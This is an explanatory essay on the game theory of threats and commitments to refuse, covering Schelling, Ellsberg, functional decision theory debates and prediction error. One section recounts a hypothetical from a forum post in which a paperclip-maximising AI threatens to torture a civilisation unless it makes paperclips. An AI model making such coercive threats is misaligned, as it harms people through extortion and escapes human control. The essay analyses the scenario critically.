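# Do committed agents beat uncommitted ones when threats are made?

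## The threat game and what it means to be committed

In game theory, a threat is a declared intention to harm someone who refuses a demand, where the harm would also hurt the threatener and its only purpose is to obtain a concession. To concede is to give the threatener all or part of what it demands. Kidnappers and blackmailers make such threats, and unions, employers and governments sometimes do too. The target can wait until it is threatened and then choose the response that hurts it least. Or it can bind itself beforehand never to concede, hoping that a threatener who foresees the refusal will leave it alone.

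The economist Thomas Schelling gave the modern form of the idea that an agent can gain by giving up some of its own options in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). The idea survives in everyday advice such as "never negotiate with terrorists" and "never pay a ransom." This advice is good under some conditions and very bad under others, and a small game is enough to begin distinguishing those conditions.

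### The game

The threatener moves first and chooses whether to threaten. If it does, the target sees the threat and either concedes or refuses. Each player's numbers show how good the outcomes are by that player's own values.

| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target concedes | −10 | +20 |
| Threat, the target refuses, and the threatener does the harm | −100 | −1 |

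The usual way to solve such a game is to reason backward, working out what the last player would do and then how the earlier player would act in anticipation. An uncommitted target chooses whatever is best for it once it sees what the other side has done. If threatened, it concedes and gets −10, because refusing would give it −100. The threatener expects this, so it threatens and gets +20 instead of 0. Conceding was the target's best choice once it was threatened, but it would have kept its 0 if the threatener had expected it to refuse.

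A committed target has fixed its response before it learns what the other side has done. Suppose the target has committed to refusing and the threatener knows this. The threatener would get −1 from threatening and 0 from not threatening, so it makes no threat and the target keeps its 0. This is the simplest form of the argument for commitment, and it depends on the threatener knowing how the target will respond. A real threatener has only an estimate, and threatens when the probability of concession is high enough to give the threat a positive expected value.

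The bottom row assumes that the threatener does the harm if the target refuses. But by then, doing the harm would lower the threatener's payoff by 1 and gain it nothing, so a threatener free to reconsider would walk away. If we add that choice to the game, with a payoff of 0 for both players, and reason backward again, the target expects no harm and refuses, so the threat is worthless. *Strategic moves and commitment*, a chapter of Jason Collins's online notes on behavioural economics, works through a case of this kind, in which a customer threatens to complain about poor service. Complaining would leave the customer at −1 and keeping quiet at 1, so the company expects silence and gives the bad service despite the threat, earning 2 instead of 1.

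So the table describes a threatener that is already bound to its threat. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that threats and promises are useful because they influence what the other player does, but once that player has acted, there is usually no reason left to carry them out. The comparison in the table is therefore a bit lopsided, because it assumes the threatener's commitment but requires the target to find a way to commit.

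Carrying out the threat need not hurt the target more than the threatener, either. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their textbook of game theory, had made greater harm to the target a condition for a plausible threat, but Schelling (1960) rejected that condition in *The Strategy of Conflict*. If the threatener's payoff in the table were −1,000 instead of −1, the uncommitted target would still prefer −10 to −100, so it would concede, provided it believed that the threatener was bound. The threatener's own loss starts to matter when it is unsure that the target will concede.

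### Threats, warnings, promises and ordinary bargaining

Schelling used the example of a trespasser to distinguish threats from warnings. A landowner who says he will call the police is giving a warning, in Schelling's terms, because he would want to call them anyway. A landowner who says he will shoot is making a threat. Both statements can take the form "leave, or else", but the landowners' incentives to follow through are quite different.

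If the threatener's −1 in the table were +3, it would gain a little from doing the harm and would prefer that to leaving the target alone, whatever anyone had committed to. A target committed to refusing would then end at −100, while an uncommitted target would give in and end at −10. Commitment therefore protects a target from harm the other side would rather not carry out, but it is useless or worse against warnings.

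Most threats include a promise not to do the harm if the target concedes. The −10 in the middle row holds only if the threatener keeps that promise, and nothing in the table obliges it to. Schelling observed that a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner may be unable to, because the prisoner cannot convincingly promise to stay silent afterwards. A target that doubts the threatener's promise has less reason to concede, whether or not the threatener is committed to its threat.

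Ordinary bargaining differs from a threat in where the parties stand if they fail to agree. A shopkeeper who will not sell below a certain price leaves the customer where he was. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses this difference to define blackmail. In blackmail, both of the options left to you are worse than the default, in which the other agent does nothing, while in trade they are better. The post acknowledges a difficulty with this definition. The default is no longer available by the time you face the demand, so it is unclear why it should matter, and the payoffs of the remaining outcomes are not enough to distinguish blackmail from trade. One commenter gives the example of a bystander who will pull a drowning child from a pond for $1,000. Doing nothing is physically the bystander's default, but most people would call the offer extortion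 because they think he has a duty to rescue the child.

Suppose a landlord writes to a tenant who is three months behind on rent, "Pay, or I will have you evicted." This is usually a warning, because the landlord would rather have the flat back than keep a tenant who pays nothing, and would evict even if no letter could change the tenant's mind. A tenant who has sworn to refuse every demand of the form "pay or else" then loses the flat and deters nobody. But if going to court is expensive and nobody else wants the flat, the same letter is a threat, because evicting the tenant would leave the landlord worse off than doing nothing.

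One hard case is a landlord with forty flats who evicts one tenant at a loss so that the other thirty-nine keep paying. He has a reason to carry out the eviction, but only because it wins concessions from other people. It seems best to call this a threat backed by reputation, but the line is not sharp, and a tenant often cannot tell which kind of landlord wrote the letter threatening eviction.

A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* proposed a rough test, which is to ask what the other side would do if it did not think you responded to incentives. An ordinary landlord would still evict you, while an extortionist would do something else. An objection in the same discussion is that this test rewards people for becoming the sort who enjoy doing harm, because their threats then look like offers. Someone who likes blowing up cars and asks $10,000 to refrain is, on the definition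 used here, giving a warning. That label sounds too kind to him, but it captures the important point that a policy of refusal will not save the car.

### What Schelling meant by commitment

According to the historian Philippe Fontaine, when Schelling turned to bargaining in the mid-1950s, the main question in American policy discussion was how to demonstrate the country's commitment to the "free world". The central example in Schelling's essay is a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so the buyer can't be persuasive simply by insisting on $16,000. Schelling has the buyer make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes $16,000 his real limit, so he doesn't need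 to lie about it, and the seller can either accept that price or keep the house.

A commitment, then, is a restriction on one's own later choices that cannot be undone, or can be undone only by taking a penalty. In the threat game, conceding leaves the target 90 better off than refusing, so the target can bind itself to refuse only if the penalty for conceding is more than 90. With a penalty of 50, it would still concede, and a threatener who knew the figures would still threaten. The target would then end up at −60, worse off than if it had not tried to commit. The threatener needs a penalty of only a little over 1 to bind itself to carrying out the harm. Economists still build on the idea of commitment. Dutta (2023), for example, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, derives each bargainer's power to commit from the cost of conceding, which depends in turn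 on what the bargainers have demanded.

Commitment is different from bluffing and from a habit of refusing. A bluffing target announces that it will never pay but remains free to, and it pays if the threatener calls the bluff. A firm that has habitually refused, turning down ten small demands, has not restricted its future choices and may well give in to the eleventh demand if that one is large. A truly obstinate man, however, is a committed agent even if he has never taken any step to bind himself, because his response does not depend on what he learns. Schelling thought that genuine obstinacy might be the best protection, because it is more convincing than feigned obstinacy.

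Reputation is harder to classify because it consists of what other people expect, so by itself it binds nobody. But a target can stake its reputation on refusing, so that conceding would destroy it and the loss would act as a penalty. In an example from Myerson, two players meet twice. At the first meeting, each could gain 20 by acting aggressively. The second meeting can go well, for 50 each, or badly, for 20 each, and a player who expects it to go badly does best to be aggressive then too. If both understand that aggression at the first meeting will spoil the second, each would lose 30 later by taking the 20 now, so neither is aggressive at the first meeting. This works only because the second meeting could credibly go either way. By the same logic, a reputation for refusing commits a target only if the reputation will be useful to it in the future, and only if the target would lose more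 by losing it than it would save by conceding.

### When a commitment works

Schelling argued that a target must show obstinacy before the threatener has bound itself to the threat: "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when the messenger arrives. If the target commits to refusing after that point, it can no longer prevent the threat, and refusing turns a payoff of −10 into −100.

The threatener must also see the commitment and believe it, because a secret vow has no effect on the decision to threaten. Schelling's examples of good practice are mostly mundane institutional design. Trucks carry signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. Bank vaults have time locks. Yale denied its instructors the power to change recorded grades, which protected them from pressure. In each case, the person a robber or an angry student would threaten cannot deliver what is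 demanded, and outsiders don't need to judge that person's character.

Finally, the commitment must be hard to undo, and contracts often are not. Schelling noted that the seller in the house example can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. A threatened target can do the same. Suppose it has bet a friend 95 that it will never give in. When a threat arrives, the friend will collect nothing if the target refuses, so the friend gains by releasing it for a fee of, say, 5. The target gains too, since it ends at −15 instead of −100. A threatener who expects this is not deterred by the bet.

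Schelling warned that both sides lose if the target's obstinacy fails to persuade the threatener and the threatener commits to the threat anyway. Later advocates of commitment sometimes omit this caveat.

### Chicken

The best-known illustration of commitment is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight at each other, and whoever swerves first loses face. If neither swerves, both die. There are two stable outcomes in which one driver definitely goes straight and the other definitely swerves. Neither driver would gain by changing his plan alone, and the payoffs don't determine which of the two outcomes occurs. *Strategic moves and commitment* describes one driver ripping out the steering wheel and throwing it from the window. The other driver can then only swerve or die, so he swerves. In his 1956 essay, Schelling described a driver who speeds up until he can't stop, and compared this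 to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", since the committed driver has made the other the last person able to prevent the crash.

In Chicken, appearing unable to choose can work as well as actually being unable to, which is what worried people about the game as a model of the Cold War. An article in the New Statesman mentions pretending to be drunk as a tactic, alongside getting rid of the steering wheel.

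A target committed to refusing resembles the driver in Chicken who has thrown away the steering wheel. But Chicken is symmetrical, and a driver who commits wins something from the other, while the target of a threat can at best keep what it already had. The target's commitment also leaves little trace when it succeeds, because the threat it prevented is never made.

### Better for whom, against whom, and when

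"Better" means better for the target by its own values. Schelling insisted that winning a conflict does not mean doing better than one's adversary, and a target that ends at −100 has done badly even if it holds the threatener to −1. What is better for the target may not be better for everyone, since a threatener that passes over a committed target may pick another victim.

The committed target's payoff depends as much on its opponent. The target gets 0 if the threatener correctly predicts that it will refuse and is free not to threaten, but −100 if the threatener misreads it or has already committed to threatening regardless.

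Whether refusing is better than conceding also depends on when the two are compared. Once the threat has arrived, conceding is worth 90 more than refusing, and arguments about deterrence don't change that. Before it arrives, a known policy of refusing may be worth 10 more than a known policy of conceding, because the policy affects whether the threat is made. People who disagree about whether refusal is wise or irrational are often answering different questions. The question here is whether a target should expect to do better by committing to refuse now or by leaving the choice until a threat arrives. The target doesn't yet know which threateners it will meet or what they will believe about it.

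## How the threatener predicts whether the target will concede

The threatener can use a rough estimate of the chance that the target will concede, because it only needs to know whether that chance is above a certain level.

### The concession threshold

Let *g* be what the threatener gains from a concession, and *c* what it loses if the target refuses and it does the harm. If the target concedes with probability *p*, making the threat is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. Making no threat is worth 0. So the threat pays when

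*p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*).

The fraction on the right is the concession threshold. In the standard threat game, the threatener gains 20 if the target concedes and loses 1 if the target refuses, so the threshold is 1/21, a little under 5%. The target therefore avoids a threat only if the threatener is more than 95% sure of a refusal. A threatener that sees a 10% chance of concession still expects to gain 1.1 by threatening.

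The threshold depends only on the ratio of the threatener's possible gain to possible loss. The essay *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* lists a high ratio among the conditions for extortion to work well. In an example from a companion essay, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000 and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Her threshold is 500/1,500, or one third. If Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers, a refusal would cost Alice $2,500. Her threshold would then rise to 2,500/3,500, or about 71%. Even if Bob is just as likely to concede as before, that likelihood may now be below her threshold.

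The threatener bears some losses whatever the target does, such as the effort of abducting someone and the risk of arrest. If these total *k*, the threshold becomes (*c* + *k*)/(*g* + *c*). With *k* = 4 in the standard game, it is 5/21, or about 24%.

All of this assumes that the threatener will do the harm if the target refuses. A threatener that plans to walk away instead has a *c* of zero, which seems to favor threatening everyone, but a target that suspects the plan is less likely to concede. The threatener therefore can't estimate *p* without considering what the target expects it to do.

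### What the target stands to lose

Daniel Ellsberg studied the target's side of this problem in a March 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968). In his model, the target chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept a refusal or punish it.

*Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, by the mathematician Bill Casselman, retells the lecture's main example, which comes from a newspaper report. A "little old lady" in a New York bank passed the teller a note saying she had acid in a glass and two men in the room, and telling him to fill a bag with banknotes. He handed over $3,420. She dropped the bag on the pavement outside and ran away when somebody picked it up and tried to return it to her.

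In Casselman's illustration, the teller loses nothing if he resists and the threatener does nothing, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she carries out the threat. If he thinks she will carry it out with probability *r*, his expected loss from resisting is 100*r*, so he should comply when *r* is above 20%. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. In the standard threat game, the target loses 10 by conceding and 100 if the harm occurs, so an uncommitted target concedes once it thinks the harm is more than 10% likely.

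The threatener's estimate therefore depends in part on how likely it thinks the target believes the harm to be. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the target puts the risk of harm above one in ten, then *p* is 0.3, which is far more than it needs. It can also try to raise *p* by making the target more afraid. Ellsberg thought threats were inherently implausible because carrying them out hurts the threatener, and he listed four ways around this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler did by actually being irrational.

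A year later, in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) applied the same ratio to nuclear war, asking how strongly the Soviet government would have to expect an American attack before it preferred to strike first. He added that the choice is less sensitive to changes in the payoffs when one option is much better than the other. The same applies to predicting concessions. If a target thinks the harm is 90% likely, it expects to lose 90 by refusing and 10 by conceding, so the threatener can misjudge the target's values quite badly and still predict its choice correctly. If the target thinks the harm is only 12% likely, it expects to lose 12 by refusing and 10 by conceding, and a small error about either figure is enough to reverse the prediction.

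Threateners sometimes misjudge whether a target will concede. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, compared the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American threats worked before any bombing began, with the failed attempt to coerce North Vietnam in 1964–65. Compared with the Soviet Union in 1962, North Vietnam had to be much surer of punishment before it would consider yielding, and it had much less reason to be sure. Many American officials thought that North Vietnam had less at stake than the United States, which Ellsberg considered a mistake. He was writing after the failure, when it was easier to see which estimates had been wrong. Still, a threatener can easily make this mistake, because it knows its own stakes directly and has to guess the target's.

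Targets can influence this prediction. A rich family can hide its money so that a kidnapper thinks it can't pay. A target can also publicly stake its reputation on refusing, a more durable method that *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions. A threatener that counts only the ransom will then overestimate *p*, because conceding would also damage the target's reputation.

### Past conduct and the conduct of others

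A target's record is easier to observe than its values, but it is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose a company has refused three demands. If it thought on each occasion that the harm was only 5% likely, it was doing what any uncommitted target in the standard game would do, and the three refusals say almost nothing about how it will respond to a threat it believes. A refusal in the face of a frightening threat is much better evidence. (Delay is evidence of a sort too, since a target that means to pay has less reason to wait.)

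The record is also incomplete, because people who pay hush money don't normally announce it, while people who refuse have good reason to. An outsider who counts the known cases will tend to underestimate how often targets concede. A target can improve its record at little loss by refusing small demands in public, then pay a large one in private. Targets have reason to protect their records because, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, giving in encourages others to make threats, so conceding to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000. That additional cost arises only if other people find out, so a target's public behaviour is a poor guide to what it does in private.

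A threatener that knows nothing about a particular target can go by how often similar targets concede. In the standard game, a threatener that can't tell the members of a group apart threatens all of them if 6% concede and none of them if 4% do. It therefore threatens even firm refusers in the first group and spares even certain conceders in the second.

It is hard to choose which group to compare the target with. A family firm with a cash reserve resembles both other family firms and other firms with cash reserves, and the two groups may concede at quite different rates. The known rates also come from targets that somebody chose to threaten, often because they looked weak, so the rates probably overstate how readily others would pay. Secret payments bias the rates in the opposite direction, and it is usually hard to tell which bias is larger.

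A single target can do little to influence how often its group concedes. Each target benefits when the others refuse, but would prefer to concede quietly when it is threatened itself. *Factors of extortion scenarios* therefore treats measures against extortion as a public goods game, since everyone benefits from them but each can leave the work to others.

### Inspecting or simulating the target

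The most direct method would be to examine how the target makes decisions, or to run a copy of it and see what the copy does. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study games of this kind in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023). They take an ordinary two-player game and let one player give up a fixed amount of its payoff to learn what the other player will do, and then make the best response.

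In the threat game, the threatener does best by threatening only the targets that will concede. Suppose a share *q* of targets concede. A threatener that always simulates its target averages 20*q*, minus whatever payoff it gives up to run the simulation. Without simulation, it can threaten everyone and average 21*q* − 1, or threaten nobody and get 0. If half of all targets concede, simulation raises its average payoff from 9.5 to 10, so it would give up at most 0.5 to simulate. If 1% concede, it would give up at most 0.2. Simulation is most valuable when *q* is 1/21, the threshold above which threatening everyone beats threatening nobody. Even there it is worth only about 0.95, less than a twentieth of the 20 that a concession brings.

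A threatener that loses very little from a refused threat has little reason to find out who the refusers are, which is a problem for the argument that refusers are safe because threateners foresee their refusal. The threatener has much more reason to find out when it would lose a lot. If the loss rises from 1 to 20, the information can be worth as much as 10.

A target that expects to be simulated also has a reason to change its behaviour. Suppose the threatener simulates the target with probability *s*, threatens without simulating with probability *t*, and otherwise does nothing. A target that refuses loses 100*t* on average, because a threatener that simulates it predicts the refusal and makes no threat. A target that concedes loses 10(*s* + *t*). Refusing is therefore better only if *s* is more than nine times *t*.

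In Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition, the simulator always makes the best response, so it never carries out a threat it would rather abandon. They acknowledge that this limits where their results apply. The calculation above avoids this restriction by treating the harm as automatic once the target refuses, but it still excludes a threatener that learns the target will refuse and threatens it anyway, perhaps to punish refusal as such.

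*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even when the two agents can read each other's source code. The target might refuse, and the threatener, seeing this, might give up. It seems just as plausible that the threatener binds itself to follow through and the target, seeing that, concedes. The essay also reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because it can make a commitment that the better predictor can verify. So a threatener that gets better at predicting its targets might become easier to deter.

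Instead of simulating the target, a threatener can use less computation by imagining itself in the target's position and assuming that the target would reason as it does. Tim Chan's *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025) is about prediction between agents that influence one another without communication or other causal contact. In a separate comment on cooperation between language models, Chan warned that other models may exploit a model that simply expects them to reason similarly. His comment wasn't about threats, but a threatener that would itself concede, and assumes that everyone else would too, could make the same mistake.

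### A predictor that makes mistakes

Any real method of prediction will misread some targets. Suppose the threatener's method gives one of two readings, "will concede" or "will refuse", and is wrong about either kind of target with probability *e*. Suppose also that a share *q* of targets really would concede. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a target will concede, given that the reading says so, is

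*q*(1 − *e*) / [*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*].

The numerator counts the conceders that the method reads correctly, and the second term in the denominator counts the refusers that it misreads. The threat pays if the whole fraction is above the concession threshold. This simplifies to

*q*/(1 − *q*) > (*c*/*g*) × *e*/(1 − *e*).

In the standard game, *c*/*g* is 1/20. At an error rate *e* of 1/11, a refuser loses as much from mistaken threats as a conceder loses from accurate ones. *e*/(1 − *e*) is then 1/10, so the threatener should act on a reading of "will concede" only if *q*/(1 − *q*) is above 1/200, which means that more than about 0.5% of targets are conceders.

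Suppose there are 1,100 targets, of whom 11 would concede and 1,089 would refuse. The threatener correctly identifies 10 of the conceders, mistakes 99 of the refusers for conceders, and threatens all 109. Only about 9% of them concede, but the threatener gains 200 from the 10 concessions and loses 99 from the 99 refusals, for a net gain of 101. Each of the 99 refusers it threatens loses 100. If all 1,100 targets would refuse, the threatener would have no reason to threaten anyone.

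Conceders expose refusers to threats, and more so as conceders become more common. When there are enough conceders, the threatener can expect to gain by threatening even a target it predicts will refuse, because the prediction might be wrong. If 1 in 11 predictions is wrong, this happens once more than a third of targets are conceders.

| Share of targets that would concede | Whom the threatener threatens | A refuser's chance of receiving a threat |
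|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.5% | Nobody | 0 |
| From about 0.5% to 33% | Targets that read as conceders | 1 in 11 |
| Above about 33% | Everyone | Certain |

Better prediction can help or hurt refusers, depending on how many targets would concede. With an error rate of 1/101, the threatener starts making threats when only 0.05% of targets are conceders, so refusers in some populations receive threats that a less accurate threatener would not make. But it mistakes far fewer refusers for conceders, and it doesn't threaten everyone until more than five sixths of the population would concede, so a refuser among many conceders is much safer with an accurate threatener.

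Assuming that the method is equally likely to misread both kinds of target probably overstates how well refusers do. In the standard game, overlooking a conceder reduces the threatener's payoff by 20, while threatening a refuser reduces it by only 1. If the threatener can choose how much evidence it needs to classify a target as a conceder, it will therefore require fairly little, deliberately accepting that it will misread refusers more often than conceders.

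### After the letter has arrived

At the other extreme, the threatener never predicts wrongly. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a new account of rational choice, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe such a blackmailer, who sends a letter only to a target who would pay. They ask whether someone who receives the letter should pay.

Causal decision theory, the most popular account among philosophers, compares the options by what is likely to happen if the agent takes each of them. Refusing can't unsend the blackmailer's letter, so the theory recommends paying. Functional decision theory instead compares what would happen if the theory itself recommended paying with what would happen if it recommended refusing. If it recommended refusing, the blackmailer would have foreseen that and sent nothing. In the standard game, the target would then get 0, compared with −10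 if the theory recommended paying, so functional decision theory recommends refusing.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, rejects this conclusion in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines somebody who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, and the target is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage future blackmail. Schwarz thinks the target should obviously pay. People who refuse may rarely be blackmailed, but this person already has been, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

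Defenders of refusal reply that people receive the letter because they are disposed to pay. Those who would pay, as Schwarz advises, receive letters regularly, while those who would refuse receive them only by mistake. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to count the effects of an agent's own dispositions, as an engineer would when designing an agent to do well over its whole lifetime. But he doesn't think this makes refusal rational for someone who already has the letter, and he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

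His fallible blackmailer changes the example in an important way. A perfect predictor never sends a letter to a target who will refuse, but a very good one sends letters to a few refusers, and according to the theory, they should accept ruin. His figures also make refusal look especially bad. If avoiding ruin is worth $100,000 to the target, then even someone choosing a disposition in advance should choose to pay, unless the blackmailer misreads fewer than about one in 100,000 refusers.

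Schwarz also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out probabilities under an impossible supposition. The target has to make such a supposition to evaluate a refusal, because it must suppose that a decision procedure gave a different answer from the one it in fact gives. This is a serious gap in a theory of rational choice, but it doesn't affect the threatener, whose readings only need to be correlated with what targets go on to do.

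There is much less disagreement about whether a target should bind itself before the prediction if it can. Schwarz discusses a related puzzle in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. A demon puts a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicts that the player will take that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that a player who can commit to leaving the $1,000 should do so if the demon hasn't yet made her prediction. The player then carries out the plan without making a later decision. Similarly, a person can believe that paying is rational once the letter arrives and still want to have lost the ability to pay before then.

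The threatener is partly trying to predict what the target believes about this argument. Someone might sincerely intend to refuse, yet would open the letter, think it over and conclude that Schwarz is right. That person is a conceder, and a good enough predictor will identify them as one. Against a predictor that sees only announcements and past behaviour, however, a target profits most by looking like a refuser and paying if a letter comes anyway. Threateners that can read a target's reasoning in detail seem to be rare, so in most real cases the target can at least try to bluff.

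Schwarz also doubts that a disposition to refuse is an advantage in every environment. In a variant of the puzzle that he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the demon puts the million in the closed box only for people who would have taken both boxes in the original. Those committed to leaving the $1,000 in the original then end up with $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000. The equivalent for threats would be a gang that looks for people known to be defiant and makes an example of them. One commenter on his post objected that, unlike vengeful demons, situations that reward trustworthy people are common in ordinary life. That seems right about trust, but how many threateners go out of their way to punish refusers is an empirical question that the puzzle can't settle.

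He himself suggests changing what the agent wants and leaving the theory of rational choice alone. In his version of the blackmail case, Donald has committed an indiscretion, and paying hush money is better for him than a scandal that would also expose the blackmailer. If Donald is proud enough to prefer the scandal to submitting, refusing is his best choice under ordinary decision theory, even after he receives the blackmail letter. His pride then works like any other penalty for conceding, so it has to outweigh what he would save by paying, and the blackmailer has to know about it.

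## How a commitment to refuse defeats a threat, and what it costs

The argument for binding oneself before any threat arrives has four premises.

1. The target binds itself to refuse before the threatener chooses whether to threaten.
2. The threatener learns of the commitment and believes it.
3. The threatener cares about results, so it threatens only when it expects to gain.
4. A refused threat leaves the threatener worse off than making no threat.

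If all four premises hold, the threatener makes no threat, because in the standard game threatening would lower its payoff from 0 to −1. This reasoning seems valid, so if a committed target is harmed anyway, at least one of the premises must have been false.

A commitment to refuse comes too late only when the threatener has already chosen to threaten and can't take that choice back. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who cannot deceive each other. One has a bomb that could destroy the island, and has become someone who always carries out his threats, even when that is worse for him. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to set it off. The other then becomes someone who always ignores threats. The bomber stops threatening him, since a threat would now gain nothing and kill them both. The commitment worked even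 though it came after many threats, and after the bomber had bound himself to carry threats out, because he still decided each time whether to make one.

Parfit then has the bomber forget for a moment that the other man has changed and demand a coconut on the usual terms. The man refuses, and the bomb kills them both. A threatener that never learned of the commitment would make this mistake every time, which is why the second premise matters. Without it, the committed target receives as many threats as anyone else and loses 100 to each instead of 10.

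Without the third premise, the target's refusal doesn't affect whether the threatener makes the threat. Without the fourth, a threatener that is certain of refusal has nothing to gain from a threat but also no reason to hold back, and even the slightest chance of a concession makes the threat worth making. People who send the same blackmail email to a million addresses are close to this position. In the standard game, the threatener loses only 1 when the target refuses, so the fourth premise is true but weak, and the concession threshold is low, at 1/21.

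### A threat from inside a simulation

A LessWrong post from April 2025 uses a thought experiment to argue that committed agents defeat uncommitted ones. In it, a civilisation in 2050 has a superintelligent AI on its side and all the resources it will ever need. The civilisation asks the AI to simulate other ways history could have gone. In half of the simulations, a different AI, whose only goal is to make paperclips, consumes the Earth.

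When people study this second AI, they find that it is addressing them. It knows that some civilisations will simulate it. It tells them that it will one day be able to simulate them in turn, and that it will torture them if it finds they have not made enough paperclips. Shutting down the simulation won't help, it adds, because something like it will go on existing elsewhere in the universe. They inspect its code, find that it really would carry out the threat, and start making paperclips. (The demands then get much worse.)

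According to the post, the civilisation's mistake was to look before it had committed. It should first have made itself unable to concede to any threat, and bound itself to answer any harm with half as much harm to the aggressor. The paperclip AI would simulate such a civilisation and find that torturing it produced no paperclips and some retaliation, so it would threaten only uncommitted civilisations. The author soon became less confident about the rest of the post, which deals with what happens when both sides commit.

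The story stipulates three of the argument's premises: the AI cares only about paperclips, it can read a civilisation's commitments by simulating it, and torture uses up resources. The argument's first premise is less secure. The civilisation checks the code to find out whether the AI would carry out its threat, but the proposed remedy depends on whether the AI spares civilisations that would have refused. If the code makes the AI torture every civilisation that makes too few paperclips, a commitment to refuse can't change what the AI does, and the committed civilisation suffers with the rest. The story doesn't specify which kind of code the AI has.

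A civilisation can avoid the threat more easily by not running the simulation. It then never receives the message, like Schelling's target who is out of town when the messenger arrives, and an AI that foresees this has little reason to threaten it. The commitment to refuse is for civilisations that want to run the simulation anyway.

### When retaliation helps

The retaliation rule goes further than refusal, and it is easiest to assess in the standard game. Each player's payoffs in that game are on their own scale, so "half as much harm" has no meaning until both scales use the same unit. Suppose both are in thousands of dollars and retaliating costs the target 5.

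| Target's policy | Target's payoff if threatened | Threatener's payoff from threatening |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | −10 | +20 |
| Refuse | −100 | −1 |
| Refuse, and retaliate for half the harm | −105 | −51 |

A threatener that knows which policy it faces threatens only the conceder, so plain refusal is enough and retaliation adds nothing. When the threatener is unsure, retaliation makes a difference. As with Alice's and Bob's buttons in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, retaliation that is certain to follow a refusal increases the threatener's loss. Here that loss rises from 1 to 51, which raises the concession threshold from 1/21 to 51/71, or about 72%.

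Suppose the threatener thinks the target is as likely to concede as to refuse. Threatening is then worth 9.5 on average if a refusing target does not retaliate, but −15.5 if it does, so a threatener who expects retaliation leaves the target alone. The retaliation rule prevents a threat in this way whenever the estimated chance of concession is between about 5% and 72%. Below that range, the threatener would not threaten even without the rule. Above it, the threatener still threatens, and if the target refuses, retaliation adds 55 of damage to the harm already done.

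Retaliation can also protect a target from some warnings, which refusal cannot do. If the other side would gain 3 by doing the harm, a refusal gives it no reason to stop, but losing 50 to retaliation would leave it with −47. Parfit similarly notes that the strong can exploit the weak through warnings, because they may lose nothing by harming them. Weak people with weapons that could destroy both sides might therefore do better if everyone knew that they carried out their threats. Parfit suggests that this may partly explain why General Gallois, a French nuclear strategist, welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons. He adds that the gain would be insecure, since the strong could respond by becoming people who ignore threats.

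The LessWrong rule punishes harm, so it does not affect a threatener that plans to walk away after a refusal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions a policy of punishing the threat itself, whether or not the threatener carries it out. This gives a bluffer something to lose and so restores the fourth premise.

A threatener can also weaken the rule by threatening a smaller harm. In the standard game, an uncommitted target gives in if it is sure to suffer a harm greater than 10 otherwise. If the threatened harm is 12, retaliation at half the harm is only 6, and the threshold drops from 72% to about 26%.

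Retaliation needs a separate commitment. Once the harm has happened, the target gains nothing by spending 5 to hurt the threatener, so the threatener may doubt that it would. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that people find it psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. That seems plausible for an angry individual, but less so for a company whose board would have to approve the expense. The essay also warns that preparing to retaliate can look like preparing to make threats, and that a willingness to retaliate can lead to escalation. Retaliating with half the harm received has some merit here. If the threatener follows the same rule, the successive harms of 100, 50, 25 and so on add up to 200, whereas the exchange would never end if each side returned the full harm.

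### The price of refusing

A perfectly firm target still suffers when a threatener mistakes it for a conceder. Suppose that the threatener threatens exactly those targets it reads as conceders, and that it misreads both kinds of target at the same rate *e*. A refuser then receives a threat with probability *e* and expects −100*e*. A conceder receives one unless the threatener misreads it, so it expects −10(1 − *e*). Refusing is better when

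100*e* < 10(1 − *e*),

which means that *e* must be below 1/11, or about 9%. If *d* is what the target loses by conceding and *h* is the harm, the limit is *d*/(*d* + *h*). The next table keeps *d* at 10 and varies the harm.

| Harm if the target refuses | Refusing is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 15 | 2 in 5 |
| 20 | 1 in 3 |
| 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 101 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,001 |

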